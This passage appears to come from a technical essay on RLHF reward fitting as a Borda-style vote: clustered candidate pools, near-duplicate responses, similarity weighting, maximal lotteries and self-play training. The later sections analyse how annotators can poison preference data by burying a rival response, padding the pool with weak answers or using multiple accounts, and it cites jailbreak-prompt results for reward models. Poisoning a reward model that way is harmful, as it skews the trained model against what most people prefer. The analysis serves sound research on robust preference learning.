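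Time was the second most concentrated of the twelve topics, measured by the share of responses that used the most common idea. On average across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, and 39% of all responses. A pool like the 20/20/60 example is therefore plausible for some prompts and too lopsided for others. These were all metaphor prompts, and an idea label doesn't capture tone, length or layout, on which the models may be more or less alike.

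Nobody knows whether human writers would cluster less. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river is among the oldest human metaphors, so a pool full of river metaphors could accurately reflect human writing. They ran a small pilot with human writers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The missing human baseline matters a great deal for claims about creativity, but it doesn't affect the Borda score, which depends on each style's share of the pool, whether or not human writing has the same shares.

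A crowded pool usually matters only where annotators disagree. Jiang and colleagues also measured disagreement, by having 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended queries. The judgements were often widely split, and for some pairs they were spread nearly evenly across all the options. Reward models' scores also tracked the average human judgement less well on the pairs where people disagreed most. So on open-ended prompts, the pool is concentrated and annotators are divided. The study did not test whether annotators' rankings have the pattern that lets a crowded pool reverse an order.

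### How preference datasets choose what to compare

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) write in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that developers usually sample the candidates for a preference dataset independently from one or more models, and show annotators at most four at a time. *Preference learning made easy* adds that in open datasets both responses in a pair often come from the same distribution. Few datasets contain candidates chosen for variety, so the candidates cluster in whatever way the models' outputs do.

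Zhang and colleagues tested how much of human opinion such samples cover. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to each prompt they saw, three edited by hand and one from a Llama model. For most prompts, the edited responses differed along one of two scales from research on world values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. People chose responses from all parts of both scales. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, the models' answers covered the range of only 41% of participants. Sets of four samples contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the hand labels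 in 80% to 91% of cases, so these percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

If every sample were equally likely to be traditional, 15% coverage in sets of four would mean that only about 4% of samples are traditional. Comparisons with a style that rare have almost no effect on other responses' Borda scores. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot user who is struggling with a loss, where some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. Suppose some religious annotators rank a warm secular reply above a spiritual one, and a spiritual one above a practical secular reply. This should raise the warm reply's score, but it has almost no effect if the pool hardly ever contains a spiritual reply. The data also contain few comparisons for estimating the spiritual reply's own score.

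Even with responses from 21 models, the preference dataset PRISM was too uniform for four standard training methods to steer a model reliably toward any of the four poles of the two scales. Zhang and colleagues did better with a single model and a prompt that asked for four responses representing diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. The prompt changes which pairs annotators see, so it changes the target too. The two responses in a pair are also no longer independent draws, and the theorem linking Bradley–Terry to Borda requires independence.

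Showing several similar responses in one query causes a different failure. Xu and colleagues demonstrated it with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers tended to be brief, and GPT-4's tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that made it choose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 queries with one answer from each model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model favoured GPT-3.5.

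Crowding hurts the crowded style here because its answers split the vote, as under plurality. The three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The usual generalisation of Bradley–Terry to several options assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so it gives the GPT-3.5 answer a higher score than any of the GPT-4 answers.

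Xu and colleagues also derive when this happens if a model generates the options at random. Suppose annotators fall into two groups, each indifferent among the responses of its favourite style, and the model writes the majority's style 80% of the time. With four options per query, the reward model prefers the minority's style unless more than 66% of annotators favour the majority's. With pairs, the threshold is exactly 50%, however often the model writes each style. Their experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, but the derivation doesn't depend on either. The result for pairs does depend on there being only two styles. With a third, like C in the example, crowding can matter in pairwise data even when annotators are indifferent within a style.

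### Is dependence on the pool a flaw or the aim?

Halpern and colleagues argue that a reward should not depend on how densely an answer appears among the samples, because that density reflects the sampling and filtering process as much as human preference. Procaccia and colleagues add that if a method is sensitive to near-duplicates, developers must design each dataset more carefully, check new data against old, and guard against people who add duplicates on purpose.

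*Preference learning made easy* offers the best case for the opposite view. It sets two requirements for any measure of model quality. First, if the model and its opponent each always give one fixed response, the measure must rise with the probability that annotators prefer the model's response. Second, if the model, the prompts or the opponent is a mixture, the measure must be the matching average over the parts of the mixture. Only win rates against the opponent satisfy both, possibly with an increasing function applied to each pairwise probability before averaging. The Borda score is the simplest of these measures. On this view, a rival that appears three times as often should count three times as much, because the aim is to beat what the opponent writes.

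The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, since the second requirement already assumes that rivals count in proportion to their frequency. The theorem also leaves the developer to choose the opponent. A win rate is meaningful if the developer has a reason to care about that opponent, most naturally because it is the model now in use.

In the 20/20/60 pool, this reason justifies choosing B if the goal is the biggest improvement on the current model. If users now receive C 60% of the time, a new model that always gave B would win 61% of comparisons with the old one, and a model that always gave A would win 57%. But once B is in use, users no longer see C, and 70% of them would prefer A to B. A developer who trains once against a fixed pool stops at B. If the developer instead collects new comparisons against B, A wins the second round and then stays ahead, because a majority prefers it to each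 alternative. *Preference learning made easy* also describes training in which the opponent improves its own win rate at the same time, so there is no fixed pool.

The defence therefore needs a pool that matches the model being replaced, sampled as users would sample it. *Preference learning made easy* meets the first condition in its experiments by comparing each trained model with the one it started from. PRISM doesn't match any single model, because its responses come from 21 of them, and a dataset that a developer reuses for years will match the model being replaced less and less.

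Even if a style is common because people like it, the Borda score uses that information badly. In the 20/20/60 example, tripling C's share relative to the others left C at 10% and shifted probability to B. A rule that took frequency as a sign of popularity would have raised C.

If density is an artefact, the target should change when only the sampling changes, and this can be tested. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, for instance by telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés, cut the average share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of classifiable responses. In the three-response example, suppose C is the most common style and A and B divide the rest equally. After training with τ = 0.1, the odds for A over B are 1.1 to 1 when C's share is 48% and 1.9 to 1 when it is 34%. When C's share is 80%, like that of the river metaphor, the odds are more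 than 3 to 1 for B. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three cases. The measured drop is uncertain, because the rewordings also doubled the share of responses that the labelling model could not classify.

But calling density an artefact doesn't give us a neutral alternative. Even equal shares depend on whether a developer lists a short and a long version of C as one entry or two, so someone has to decide which responses count as the same. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that similarity weights, the main proposed remedy, still depend on a chosen measure of distance.

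Other training errors may hide a change of this size in the target. *Preference learning made easy* trained a small language model using 72 combinations of dataset, objective, regularisation strength and preference estimate, across two datasets. The trained models' win rates against their starting points ranged from about 34% to 70%, so some runs made the model worse. No objective was best throughout, and how well the optimisation succeeded predicted the win rate better than the choice of target did. These runs did not vary the pool, so they indicate the scale only indirectly. Procaccia and colleagues did vary the pool in a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris", which compared the usual reward model with a similarity-weighted one.

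## Can the effect of near-duplicates be removed?

Procaccia and colleagues ran the Paris experiment to test a remedy. They give a response less weight the more responses like it the pool contains, so that a cluster of near-duplicates counts roughly as one. They prove that this keeps the fitted rewards stable, under assumptions that real preference data only partly meet. Another family of methods is unaffected by exact copies and needs no measure of similarity, because it uses the majority preference between each pair of responses instead of averages over a pool.

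### Why the standard fit fails

Robustness to near-duplicates requires that a close copy receive nearly the same reward as its original and that adding the copy barely change the existing rewards. This is stronger than Tideman's criterion, which protects only the identity of the winner. Procaccia and colleagues want the stronger requirement because RLHF trains the policy on all the rewards, not just the highest one.

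Closeness means the distance between vectors that represent the responses, such as embeddings. The proof assumes that each annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a constant K times the distance between them. It also assumes that each annotator chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. As a copy approaches its original, annotators therefore choose between the two at close to 50–50. These assumptions rule out the teaming effect that occurs when a copy has a tiny flaw that everyone spots.

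The requirement also applies only when the data contain the true win rate for every pair. When data are sparse, extra comparisons involving a copy can give information about the original, and the rewards should then change.

A counterexample with three types of annotators and three responses shows that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, fails even when the copy is exact.

| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
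|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| b | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| c | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

An annotator picks their favourite over their second choice with odds of 10 to 1, and over their last choice with odds of 100 to 1. Averaged over the population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% and c beats a 55%. The average win rates with and without an exact copy of c are as follows.

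| Pool | a | b | c | Copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **0.530** | 0.500 | 0.470 | |
| a, b, c, copy of c | 0.510 | **0.535** | 0.478 | 0.478 |

Adding a copy of c changes the winner from a to b. The fit ranks responses by average win rate, so at least one reward must have changed. Requiring the copy to be closer to c would not prevent this, because the distance between them is already zero. With a negligible penalty, a's reward is about 0.12 above b's before the copy is added and about 0.10 below it afterwards, so one of the two rewards must have moved by at least about 0.11.

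Merging exact copies before the fit removes their effect, but Procaccia and colleagues argue that no such preprocessing makes the standard fit robust to near-duplicates. For example, suppose a developer merges any responses closer together than a cutoff distance, and two responses in the pool are exactly that distance apart, so they count separately. Adding a near-duplicate of one that lies between them can cause all three to be merged, because it is closer than the cutoff to both.

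### Weighting responses by the space around them

The remedy uses a response space, a region that represents all the answers someone could give. Each sampled response receives a weight w equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled response. Responses that tie for nearest split the tied region evenly, and the weights add up to one. This division of the space is called a Voronoi diagram.

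Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with responses at three corners of a unit square, then add a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 from the response at (1, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

The copy takes almost all of the original's weight because it lies on the side facing the rest of the square. This uneven split does no harm if annotators value the two alike. Their combined weight matters more, and it is only 0.420, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. The increase shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original. With equal counting, the original's share of a third would have become a combined share of a half.

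The weighted fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and each penalty term by one weight:

L(r) = −Σ_x Σ_y w(x) w(y) P(x ≻ y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ_x w(x) r(x)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The same derivation as in the first section, with the weights w in place of the pool μ, gives

Σ_y w(y) P(x ≻ y) = λ r(x) + Σ_y w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

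The fit therefore ranks responses by their weighted win rate, the left side of this equation. The target is still Borda-style, but with a different reference pool. If the sampled responses are spread evenly over the space, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the standard fit, apart from the scale of the penalty.

In the example with A, B and C, two indifferent copies of C made B win by 0.610 to 0.570 under equal counting. If the three versions of C share one third of the weight, the scores return to 0.583 for A and 0.517 for B. The weights don't have to be thirds. For example, if A, B and C are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the square, A leads by 0.569 to 0.519. When an indifferent copy of C is added at (0.9, 1), A still leads by 0.569 to 0.537, whereas equal counting would have produced a tie.

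The proof that the weighted fit is robust turns the old loss into the new one in three steps. First, the weights change by an amount proportional to the copy's distance ε from the original. Next, the original splits into two identical responses that share its weight, which leaves every reward unchanged. Finally, the second response gets the copy's true win rates, which differ from the original's by an amount proportional to ε. In total, the loss changes by at most a constant multiple of ε.

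A small change in the loss can still move the location of its minimum by a larger amount, and the proof bounds the change in rewards by a multiple of √ε. Halving the permitted change in rewards therefore requires a copy four times as close. The multiple grows as λ or the smallest weight in the pool shrinks. In the square, the original's weight of 0.025 loosens the bound for the next addition. The guarantee is therefore weaker in pools that already contain many near-duplicates, the pools it is meant for. Halpern and colleagues state the property with one distance that works for every pool, which is stronger than what the proof establishes.

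### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write short descriptions of Paris, each focused on one topic, and to simulate the annotators. The simulated population had the same structure as the counterexample.

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
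| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topics of the two descriptions at random from food, art and romance. For the second, they added "restaurants" to the list, which raised the share of food-related topics from a third to a half. The annotator types stayed the same, and none had a stated view on restaurants.

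They then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets, and romance had the highest in both.

The Borda formula predicts the standard fit's reversal. If each simulated annotator always followed the ranking of its type, romance would lead art by 0.533 to 0.500 in the first pool, and art would lead romance by 0.550 to 0.500 in the second. Art gains because 30% of annotators rank it above food and food above romance, while none rank romance above food and food above art. The experiment adds evidence that the effect persists with a neural network, real text and only one comparison per description, none of which the theorem covers.

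The study provides no evidence about how often this happens. The researchers chose the population and topics to produce a reversal, and they say that their results don't show how frequent or pervasive clones are. They also doubt that a plain request to describe Paris would yield answers so sharply divided by topic. The study also doesn't test the first half of the requirement, that a reworded answer should receive nearly the same reward as the original. It reports only average rewards for whole topics, which can stay the same even as the rewards for two paraphrases of one description diverge.

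### What the weights depend on

The weights depend on the chosen embedding, distance and response space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer therefore has to decide when two responses count as close, instead of searching for duplicates.

An embedding can put different responses close together and equivalent ones far apart. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit may have almost identical embeddings, though one is right and the other wrong. The assumption about annotators' rewards then holds only with a very large K, and the weights treat the two solutions as partial duplicates. Conversely, a bulleted list and a paragraph with the same content may lie far apart and take up two regions, even if annotators don't care about the format.

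The second kind of error leaves room for manipulation. Suppose the response space is a line from 0 to 1 that mostly measures length, and annotators are indifferent to length. A sits at 0, B at 0.4 and C at 1. C's region covers 30% of the line, and A wins. Someone then adds paraphrases of C at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each is 0.1 from an existing version, so it looks like a near-duplicate when added. Together they expand C's region to 55% of the line, and B wins. The theorem bounds the effect of a single addition, but the small changes it permits can add up.

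Weighting can also change the winner when there are no copies. In the three-response example, A's weighted score minus B's is 0.2 × (1 − 2w(C)), so A wins exactly when C's region covers less than half the space. If A is at 0 on the line, B at 0.1 and C at 0.6, C's region covers 65% of the space and B wins by 0.653 to 0.593, whereas A would win under equal counting. C gets the extra weight because it is unlike A and B, which may or may not be a good reason to give it more weight.

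A person can look at a two-dimensional map and judge whether the regions make sense, but the Paris study used 1,500 dimensions. It took the unit cube as the response space and estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random vectors from the cube and assigning each to its nearest description. Most vectors in such a cube don't correspond to any sensible answer about Paris.

The weights also depend on arbitrary details of the coordinate system. Suppose the cube runs from 0 to 1 along each axis, as the square does. A random vector s is nearest to the response y with the largest value of 2 s·y − ‖y‖². Averaged over all s, this value is the sum of y's coordinates minus the sum of their squares, so a response tends to gain weight when its coordinates have a large sum. The study's coordinates came from principal component analysis, which re-expresses vectors along new axes, and the positive direction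 of each axis is arbitrary. Flipping an axis changes the responses' weights but leaves all distances between them unchanged.

Procaccia and colleagues recognized the problem with the cube and repeated the analysis in a space that kept each coordinate within a factor of two of an observed one. Romance again came first in both datasets. This is reassuring for averages over hundreds of descriptions per topic, but it provides little evidence about the weight of any single description.

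Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but developers often generate two new responses for each judgement. To apply the theory in that case, they suggest grouping responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one alternative, so that each pair of clusters has many comparisons. Some clusters could still be near-duplicates of each other, and the result would depend on how the developer draws the boundaries.

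Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, so a few comparisons between isolated responses can dominate the fit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comparisons have nine times the weight of the others. The usual formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 360, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 360 equally weighted comparisons.

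Another drawback of weighting is that it changes what the score means. The weighted loss approximates the loss for a dataset that contains every response in the space, with each unsampled response replaced by the nearest sampled one. The weighted score is the chance of beating an opponent that picks a random point in embedding space and replies with the closest sampled answer, and no user will ever meet that opponent. This matters to a developer who wants the biggest improvement over the model in use, but it matters little to one who regards the sampling frequencies as accidental.

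Neither fit recovers how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can do so from pairwise data, even with two responses and two equally common types of annotators. In one population, everyone values b about 0.69 more than a. In another, half value b about 6.9 more than a, and the other half value it about 0.69 less. Annotators choose a over b one third of the time in both populations, but b's average advantage is 0.69 in the first and about 3.1 in the second.

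### Maximal lotteries and exact copies

A maximal lottery needs no weights because it does not average over a pool. It is the safest strategy in a game where two players each pick a distribution over responses. The first player's payoff is the average margin, P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x), where x is drawn from the first player's distribution and y from the second's. A maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one when there are finitely many responses.

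An exact copy adds a row and a column to the table of margins that are identical to the original's. Moving probability between the copy and the original changes no payoff, so their combined probability equals what the original had before the copy was added. This works only if annotators who are forced to choose between identical responses pick each half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that annotators may tend to choose whichever response comes first, so developers should randomise the order.

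In the three-response example, A beats both rivals, so the lottery puts all its probability on A however many copies of C the pool contains. The counterexample from the weighted-fit paper is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Its maximal lottery gives a and c 42.5% each and b 15%. Adding the copy of c leaves the probabilities of a and b unchanged, and the two versions of c can split c's 42.5% in any way. The same copy switched the Borda winner from a to b.

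Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward the same solution, the policy with the best worst-case chance of producing a preferred response against any other policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution is the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. Because a language model has too many possible responses to list, practical versions use self-play, training the policy against earlier or current versions of itself.

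With the usual penalty for leaving the starting model, the solution of the game satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(S_π(y)/τ), where S_π(y) = Σ_c π(c) · P(y ≻ c).

This has the same form as the win-rate solution in the first section, except that the trained policy is its own reference pool. In the three-response example, with an equal start and τ = 0.1, the solution gives A 63%, B 18% and C 19%. The fixed 20/20/60 pool gave B 54% and A 36% at the same τ. With τ = 0.01, the policy puts about 99% on A.

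This formula does not depend on the mix of responses in the labelled data, but the mix still affects the result. A developer has to estimate P(y ≻ c) from labels, and will estimate it badly for styles that rarely appear. The starting model also matters, because styles it already writes often start with an advantage.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2b, a small Google model, with a prompt that asked for a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population with the preferences in their five-person colour example. With only red and blue available, standard RLHF and a self-play method both learned to answer blue, the majority's choice. They then added green, which all five people rank directly below red. Standard RLHF now learned to answer red with probability near 1, while the self-play method still answered blue. They present this as a test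 of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Green is also a clone of red by Tideman's definition, and the preferences match the earlier 60–40 contest with an inferior copy, so the switch to red shows the teaming effect in a trained language model.

When trained on a three-way preference cycle instead, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled arbitrarily on one colour. These experiments demonstrate the mathematics cleanly with one-word answers, but they do not show how well self-play finds the solution when responses are paragraphs or when the preference estimates are poor.

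There is also a welfare argument for lotteries. Halpern and colleagues describe results on distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average reward any policy could achieve and the average reward of the chosen one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. For large η, the Borda winner's distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². A maximal lottery has distortion of at most about η/2, and no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can do better in the worst case.

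### Why near-copies can still move a lottery

A lottery can change abruptly with small differences between responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, approximate clones can affect it however close they are to exact clones.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Then suppose we add a version of A with one better word, and 50.1% prefer it to the original and 60% prefer it to B. The new version beats every other response, so the lottery always picks it, and the original's probability drops from 100% to 0%. This would violate the robustness requirement as badly as possible if the requirement were restated for probabilities instead of rewards. Users would hardly notice, because they would receive almost the same answer.

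The change matters more when two different answers are nearly tied. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer A to B, and the lottery picks A. Someone adds a slightly polished version of B, which 51% prefer to B and 50.1% prefer to A. All the probability moves from A to the polished B, although the share of annotators who prefer it to A is only 0.2 percentage points higher than the share who prefer the original B to A.

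Away from such ties, near-copies mostly change how probability is divided within a group of similar answers. If the lottery for the original pool is unique, each group's total probability approaches its value without the copies as the copies approach their originals. This is because a small change in a game's payoffs cannot produce solutions far from all the old ones.

Borda scores have the opposite weakness, since adding enough copies can move them a long way, while a 0.2-point change in preferences moves them by less than 0.2 points. The penalty in Nash learning smooths a lottery's jumps, because the policy responds gradually to differences in win rate. In the tied example with τ = 0.1, the polished version of B would gain only a little on A from its extra support. However, a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model and its clusters.

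### Clone-proof ratings and runoffs

The same idea applies to rating language models. Researchers often rank models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to head-to-head comparisons, so adding several versions of one model can change the order of the others. A clone-proof rating scores each model by its win rate against the maximal lottery over all models instead of its average win rate.

If A, B and C in the example were models, their ratings would be 0.50, 0.30 and 0.45, and adding copies of C would not change them. The drawback is that only results against the lottery's members count. The lottery contains only A, so C ranks above B because it does better against A, even though B beats C 75% of the time. A Borda rating uses all the results and is more informative about models below the top, as long as nobody adds many near-duplicates to the pool.

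Runoffs are another way to remove the effect of exact copies. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer showed that no non-trivial scoring rule is independent of clones, but their result does not cover rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. In an instant runoff, each voter's ballot counts for their favourite among the remaining candidates, and each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes.

In the three-response example, A starts with 45% of the votes, B with 30% and C with 25%. C is eliminated, its supporters move to A, and A beats B by 70 to 30. If C has two equally good copies, its supporters split into three groups of about 8%. As each version is eliminated, its votes pass to the remaining ones, until the last version of C holds 25% and is eliminated as before. A also still wins if it is cloned. Two versions of A with 22.5% each start behind B and C, but when one is eliminated, its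 votes pass to the other, which then has 45%.

A runoff requires knowing each voter's favourite among all the remaining responses, information that preference datasets rarely contain. An annotator who compares two responses from a large pool reveals only which of those two they prefer. Maximal lotteries require only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, so they are much easier to estimate from the comparisons that developers already collect.

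## How can an annotator gain by misreporting?

According to a well-known story, someone told Jean-Charles de Borda that voters could cheat under his rule by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. He replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Barnett, in *The French Connection* (2020), treats the remark as reported speech and quotes it from Jean Mascart's 1919 biography, published 120 years after Borda's death. The story may come from S. F. Lacroix, who had known Borda and published an account of his work in 1800.

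The objection is correct whether or not Borda gave that answer. *La pensée politique francophone*, a set of university lecture slides, illustrates it with 21 voters and a rule that gives 3, 2 and 1 points. Thirteen voters rank A above B above C, and eight rank B above A above C. A wins by 55 to 50. If the eight voters instead rank C above A, A's total falls to 47 and B wins, still with 50 points.

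Dummett defended the Borda count because it is sensitive to strength of preference, and burying exploits that sensitivity. A voter who slightly prefers B to A can claim the largest possible preference by moving C between them. The slides also quote Pierre Daunou, who reviewed the rule for the French National Institute in 1801 and objected that a candidate's rank is not the same as a voter's relative esteem for that candidate.

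### Burying with pairwise labels

Annotators can bury a rival response even when they compare only two responses at a time. Suppose 51% of annotators rank A, B, C and 49% rank B, A, C, and the pool contains the three responses in equal shares. The 49% answer honestly when comparing A with B or B with C, but always choose C over A.

| Labels from the 49% | S(A) | S(B) | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all honest | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.167 |
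| C chosen over A | 0.507 | 0.663 | 0.330 |

B now wins, although a majority prefers A to B and everyone prefers A to C. The lie lowers A's score but doesn't raise B's, since these annotators already choose B in every comparison.

Far fewer than 49% of annotators need to lie. A leads by 0.02 points per ballot when everyone reports honestly, and this lead shrinks by 0.01 for each 1% of annotators who bury A, so any group larger than 2% of all annotators can reverse it.

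The false labels are hard to spot. Each liar's answers fit a consistent ranking, B above C above A, so a check for contradictions would not catch them. If all 49% lie, annotators appear almost evenly split between A and C, which looks like an ordinary difference of taste.

Siththaranjan and colleagues present the incentive to misreport as a key implication of their theorem and warn that it makes RLHF vulnerable. Their main text supports this claim by citing Dummett's work on the Borda count, not by proving a new theorem about incentives. The inference is sound for the idealised fit, where the fitted rewards put responses in Borda order, so the false labels in the example would give B a higher reward than A. But a result about elections concerns who wins, while annotators who care about a language model care about everything it writes, so whether lying benefits them depends on the trained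 policy as well as the ranking.

### How near-duplicates strengthen a lie

If everyone in this example is honest, adding copies of C doesn't change the order of A and B, because all annotators rank C below both. The copies matter once some annotators lie, because each copy gives them another comparison in which to mark A down.

Let q be the share of annotators who prefer B to A, with q below one half, and suppose they all bury A. Let the pool contain A, B and k versions of C in equal shares. Adding up each response's win rates, with one half for the comparison with itself, gives

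A: ½ + (1 − q) + k(1 − q)

B: ½ + q + k

B wins when q + k > (1 + k)(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > 1/(k + 2).

| Versions of C in the pool | C's share of the pool | Minority needed to elect B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | more than 33.3% |
| 2 | 50% | more than 25% |
| 4 | 67% | more than 16.7% |
| 8 | 80% | more than 10% |

More generally, if C's style has a total share w of the pool, the minority wins when q > (1 − w)/2, however A and B divide the rest. The threshold therefore depends on how often the pool produces the weak style, as in the earlier section on clustered samples. A language model that writes C 80% of the time makes a 10% minority as powerful as eight deliberate copies would. Similarity weights that cut C's share to a third would restore the threshold to a third, but a minority larger than that could still win.

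An interested party can easily prepare a pool by adding a batch of weak answers. Copies of a favourite answer might attract attention, but weak answers look harmless because honest annotators reject them every time.

Misreporting can also defend against clones. In Crooked Timber's contest between one Red candidate and two Blues, Red needs more than two thirds of the electorate to win if all voters honestly rank the second Blue just below the first. If the Red voters split their lower rankings evenly instead, that threshold falls to four sevenths, or 57%. If they know which Blue candidate the Blue voters will put first, they can all rank that candidate last, and any Red majority wins. The Blue voters' best reply is therefore to secretly agree on a randomly chosen Blue candidate to rank first.

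### When both sides bury

Suppose 12% of annotators prefer B to A, and the pool has eight versions of C. This minority is above the 10% threshold, so it can make B win by ranking A below every version of C. The other 88% can then respond by ranking B below every version of C.

| Who buries | S(A) | S(B) | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.938 | 0.862 | 0.400 |
| the 12% | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.412 |
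| both groups | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0.500 |

A wins again, but C now outranks B, although every annotator prefers B to C. This matters more than it would in an election, where only the winner takes office, because a language model trained on these scores can write any of the three. Under the win-rate objective with τ = 0.1 and a starting model that writes each style a third of the time, the policy would write C 0.3% of the time with honest labels and 3.2% of the time if both groups bury.

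Burying by a little more than 2.5% of all annotators, or about three in every hundred of the majority, would have been enough to put A back in front while keeping B well ahead of C. But annotators who label separately have no way to agree on who should lie.

With three factions, the response that everyone likes least can win. Suppose 34% of annotators favour A, 33% favour B and 33% favour D. All of them rank C last, and each faction is evenly split on the order of the other two responses. With honest labels, C gets no points and A narrowly wins, with 201 points per 100 annotators to 199.5 each for B and D. Now suppose each faction ranks its favourite first and C second to lower both rivals' scores. C then gets 200 points and wins, because no other response can get more than 168.

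| Who buries | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 201 | 199.5 | 199.5 | 0 |
| B's faction | 168 | 199.5 | 166.5 | 66 |
| B's and D's factions | 135 | 166.5 | 166.5 | 132 |
| all three | 135 | 132.5 | 132.5 | 200 |

C wins by a wide margin when all three factions bury. Voting theorists call such a candidate a dark horse. C would still win if the factions coordinated their lower rankings to help A, because A could then get at most 168 points.

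B's faction gains if it alone buries, but once two factions bury, the third makes the result worse for itself by joining them, since it would rather have B or D than C. Each faction's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, and the bad outcome happens when all three expect the others to be honest.

### How much can one annotator do?

Suppose an annotator supplies a share s of the labels on each pair, and falsifies the comparisons between a response a and a set of other responses F. Each false label removes a win from a, so the change in a's score is at most

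|ΔS(a)| ≤ s · μ(F),

where μ(F) is the total pool share of the responses in F. An annotator with 1% of the labels who buries A below a style with a third of the pool can lower A's score by at most 0.0033. If the style makes up 80% of the pool, the limit is 0.008. No annotator can move any score by more than their share of the labels.

Whether this changes the winner depends on the margin. In the 51–49 example, one annotator with more than 2% of the labels can reverse the result alone, so a developer would need at least 50 annotators with equal shares of the labels to prevent it. With eight versions of C in the pool, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and the developer would need at least 400 annotators.

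Misreporting can also change the trained policy without changing the winner. Under the win-rate objective, burying A below C multiplies the policy's odds of writing A over B by exp(−s · μ(C)/τ). Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and τ is 0.01. With equal pool shares, honest labels in the 51–49 example would lead to a policy that writes A 66% of the time, and one annotator with 1% of the labels could cut that to 58%. If C had 80% of the pool, the same annotator could cut it from 55% to 35%. With equal shares and τ = 0.1, the effect would be less than one percentage point.

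The share s has to be measured on the comparisons relevant to a given prompt, not on the whole dataset. Borda scores are specific to a prompt, and many datasets have one label per pair, so one person may supply every label on a prompt while supplying a tiny share of the dataset. The reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so other people's labels on similar prompts dilute that influence, by an amount that depends on how many other annotators saw such prompts. An annotator who labels most of the comparisons on an obscure subject or in a less common language therefore has far more influence there than the total number of annotators suggests.

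Holding several accounts raises s. Someone with 10 of 1,000 equally active accounts supplies 1% of the labels instead of 0.1%. When those accounts give the same false label, they also look like independent people agreeing, and spreading false labels across them leaves each account with few suspicious answers. A limit on labels per account therefore protects the target only if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

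Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on how blocs of labels move a real reward model, though none of their annotators were lying. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not reveal which criterion applied. They then counted how often, on 187 jailbreak prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

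| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| both criteria, half each | 25.1% |
| helpfulness only | 52.4% |

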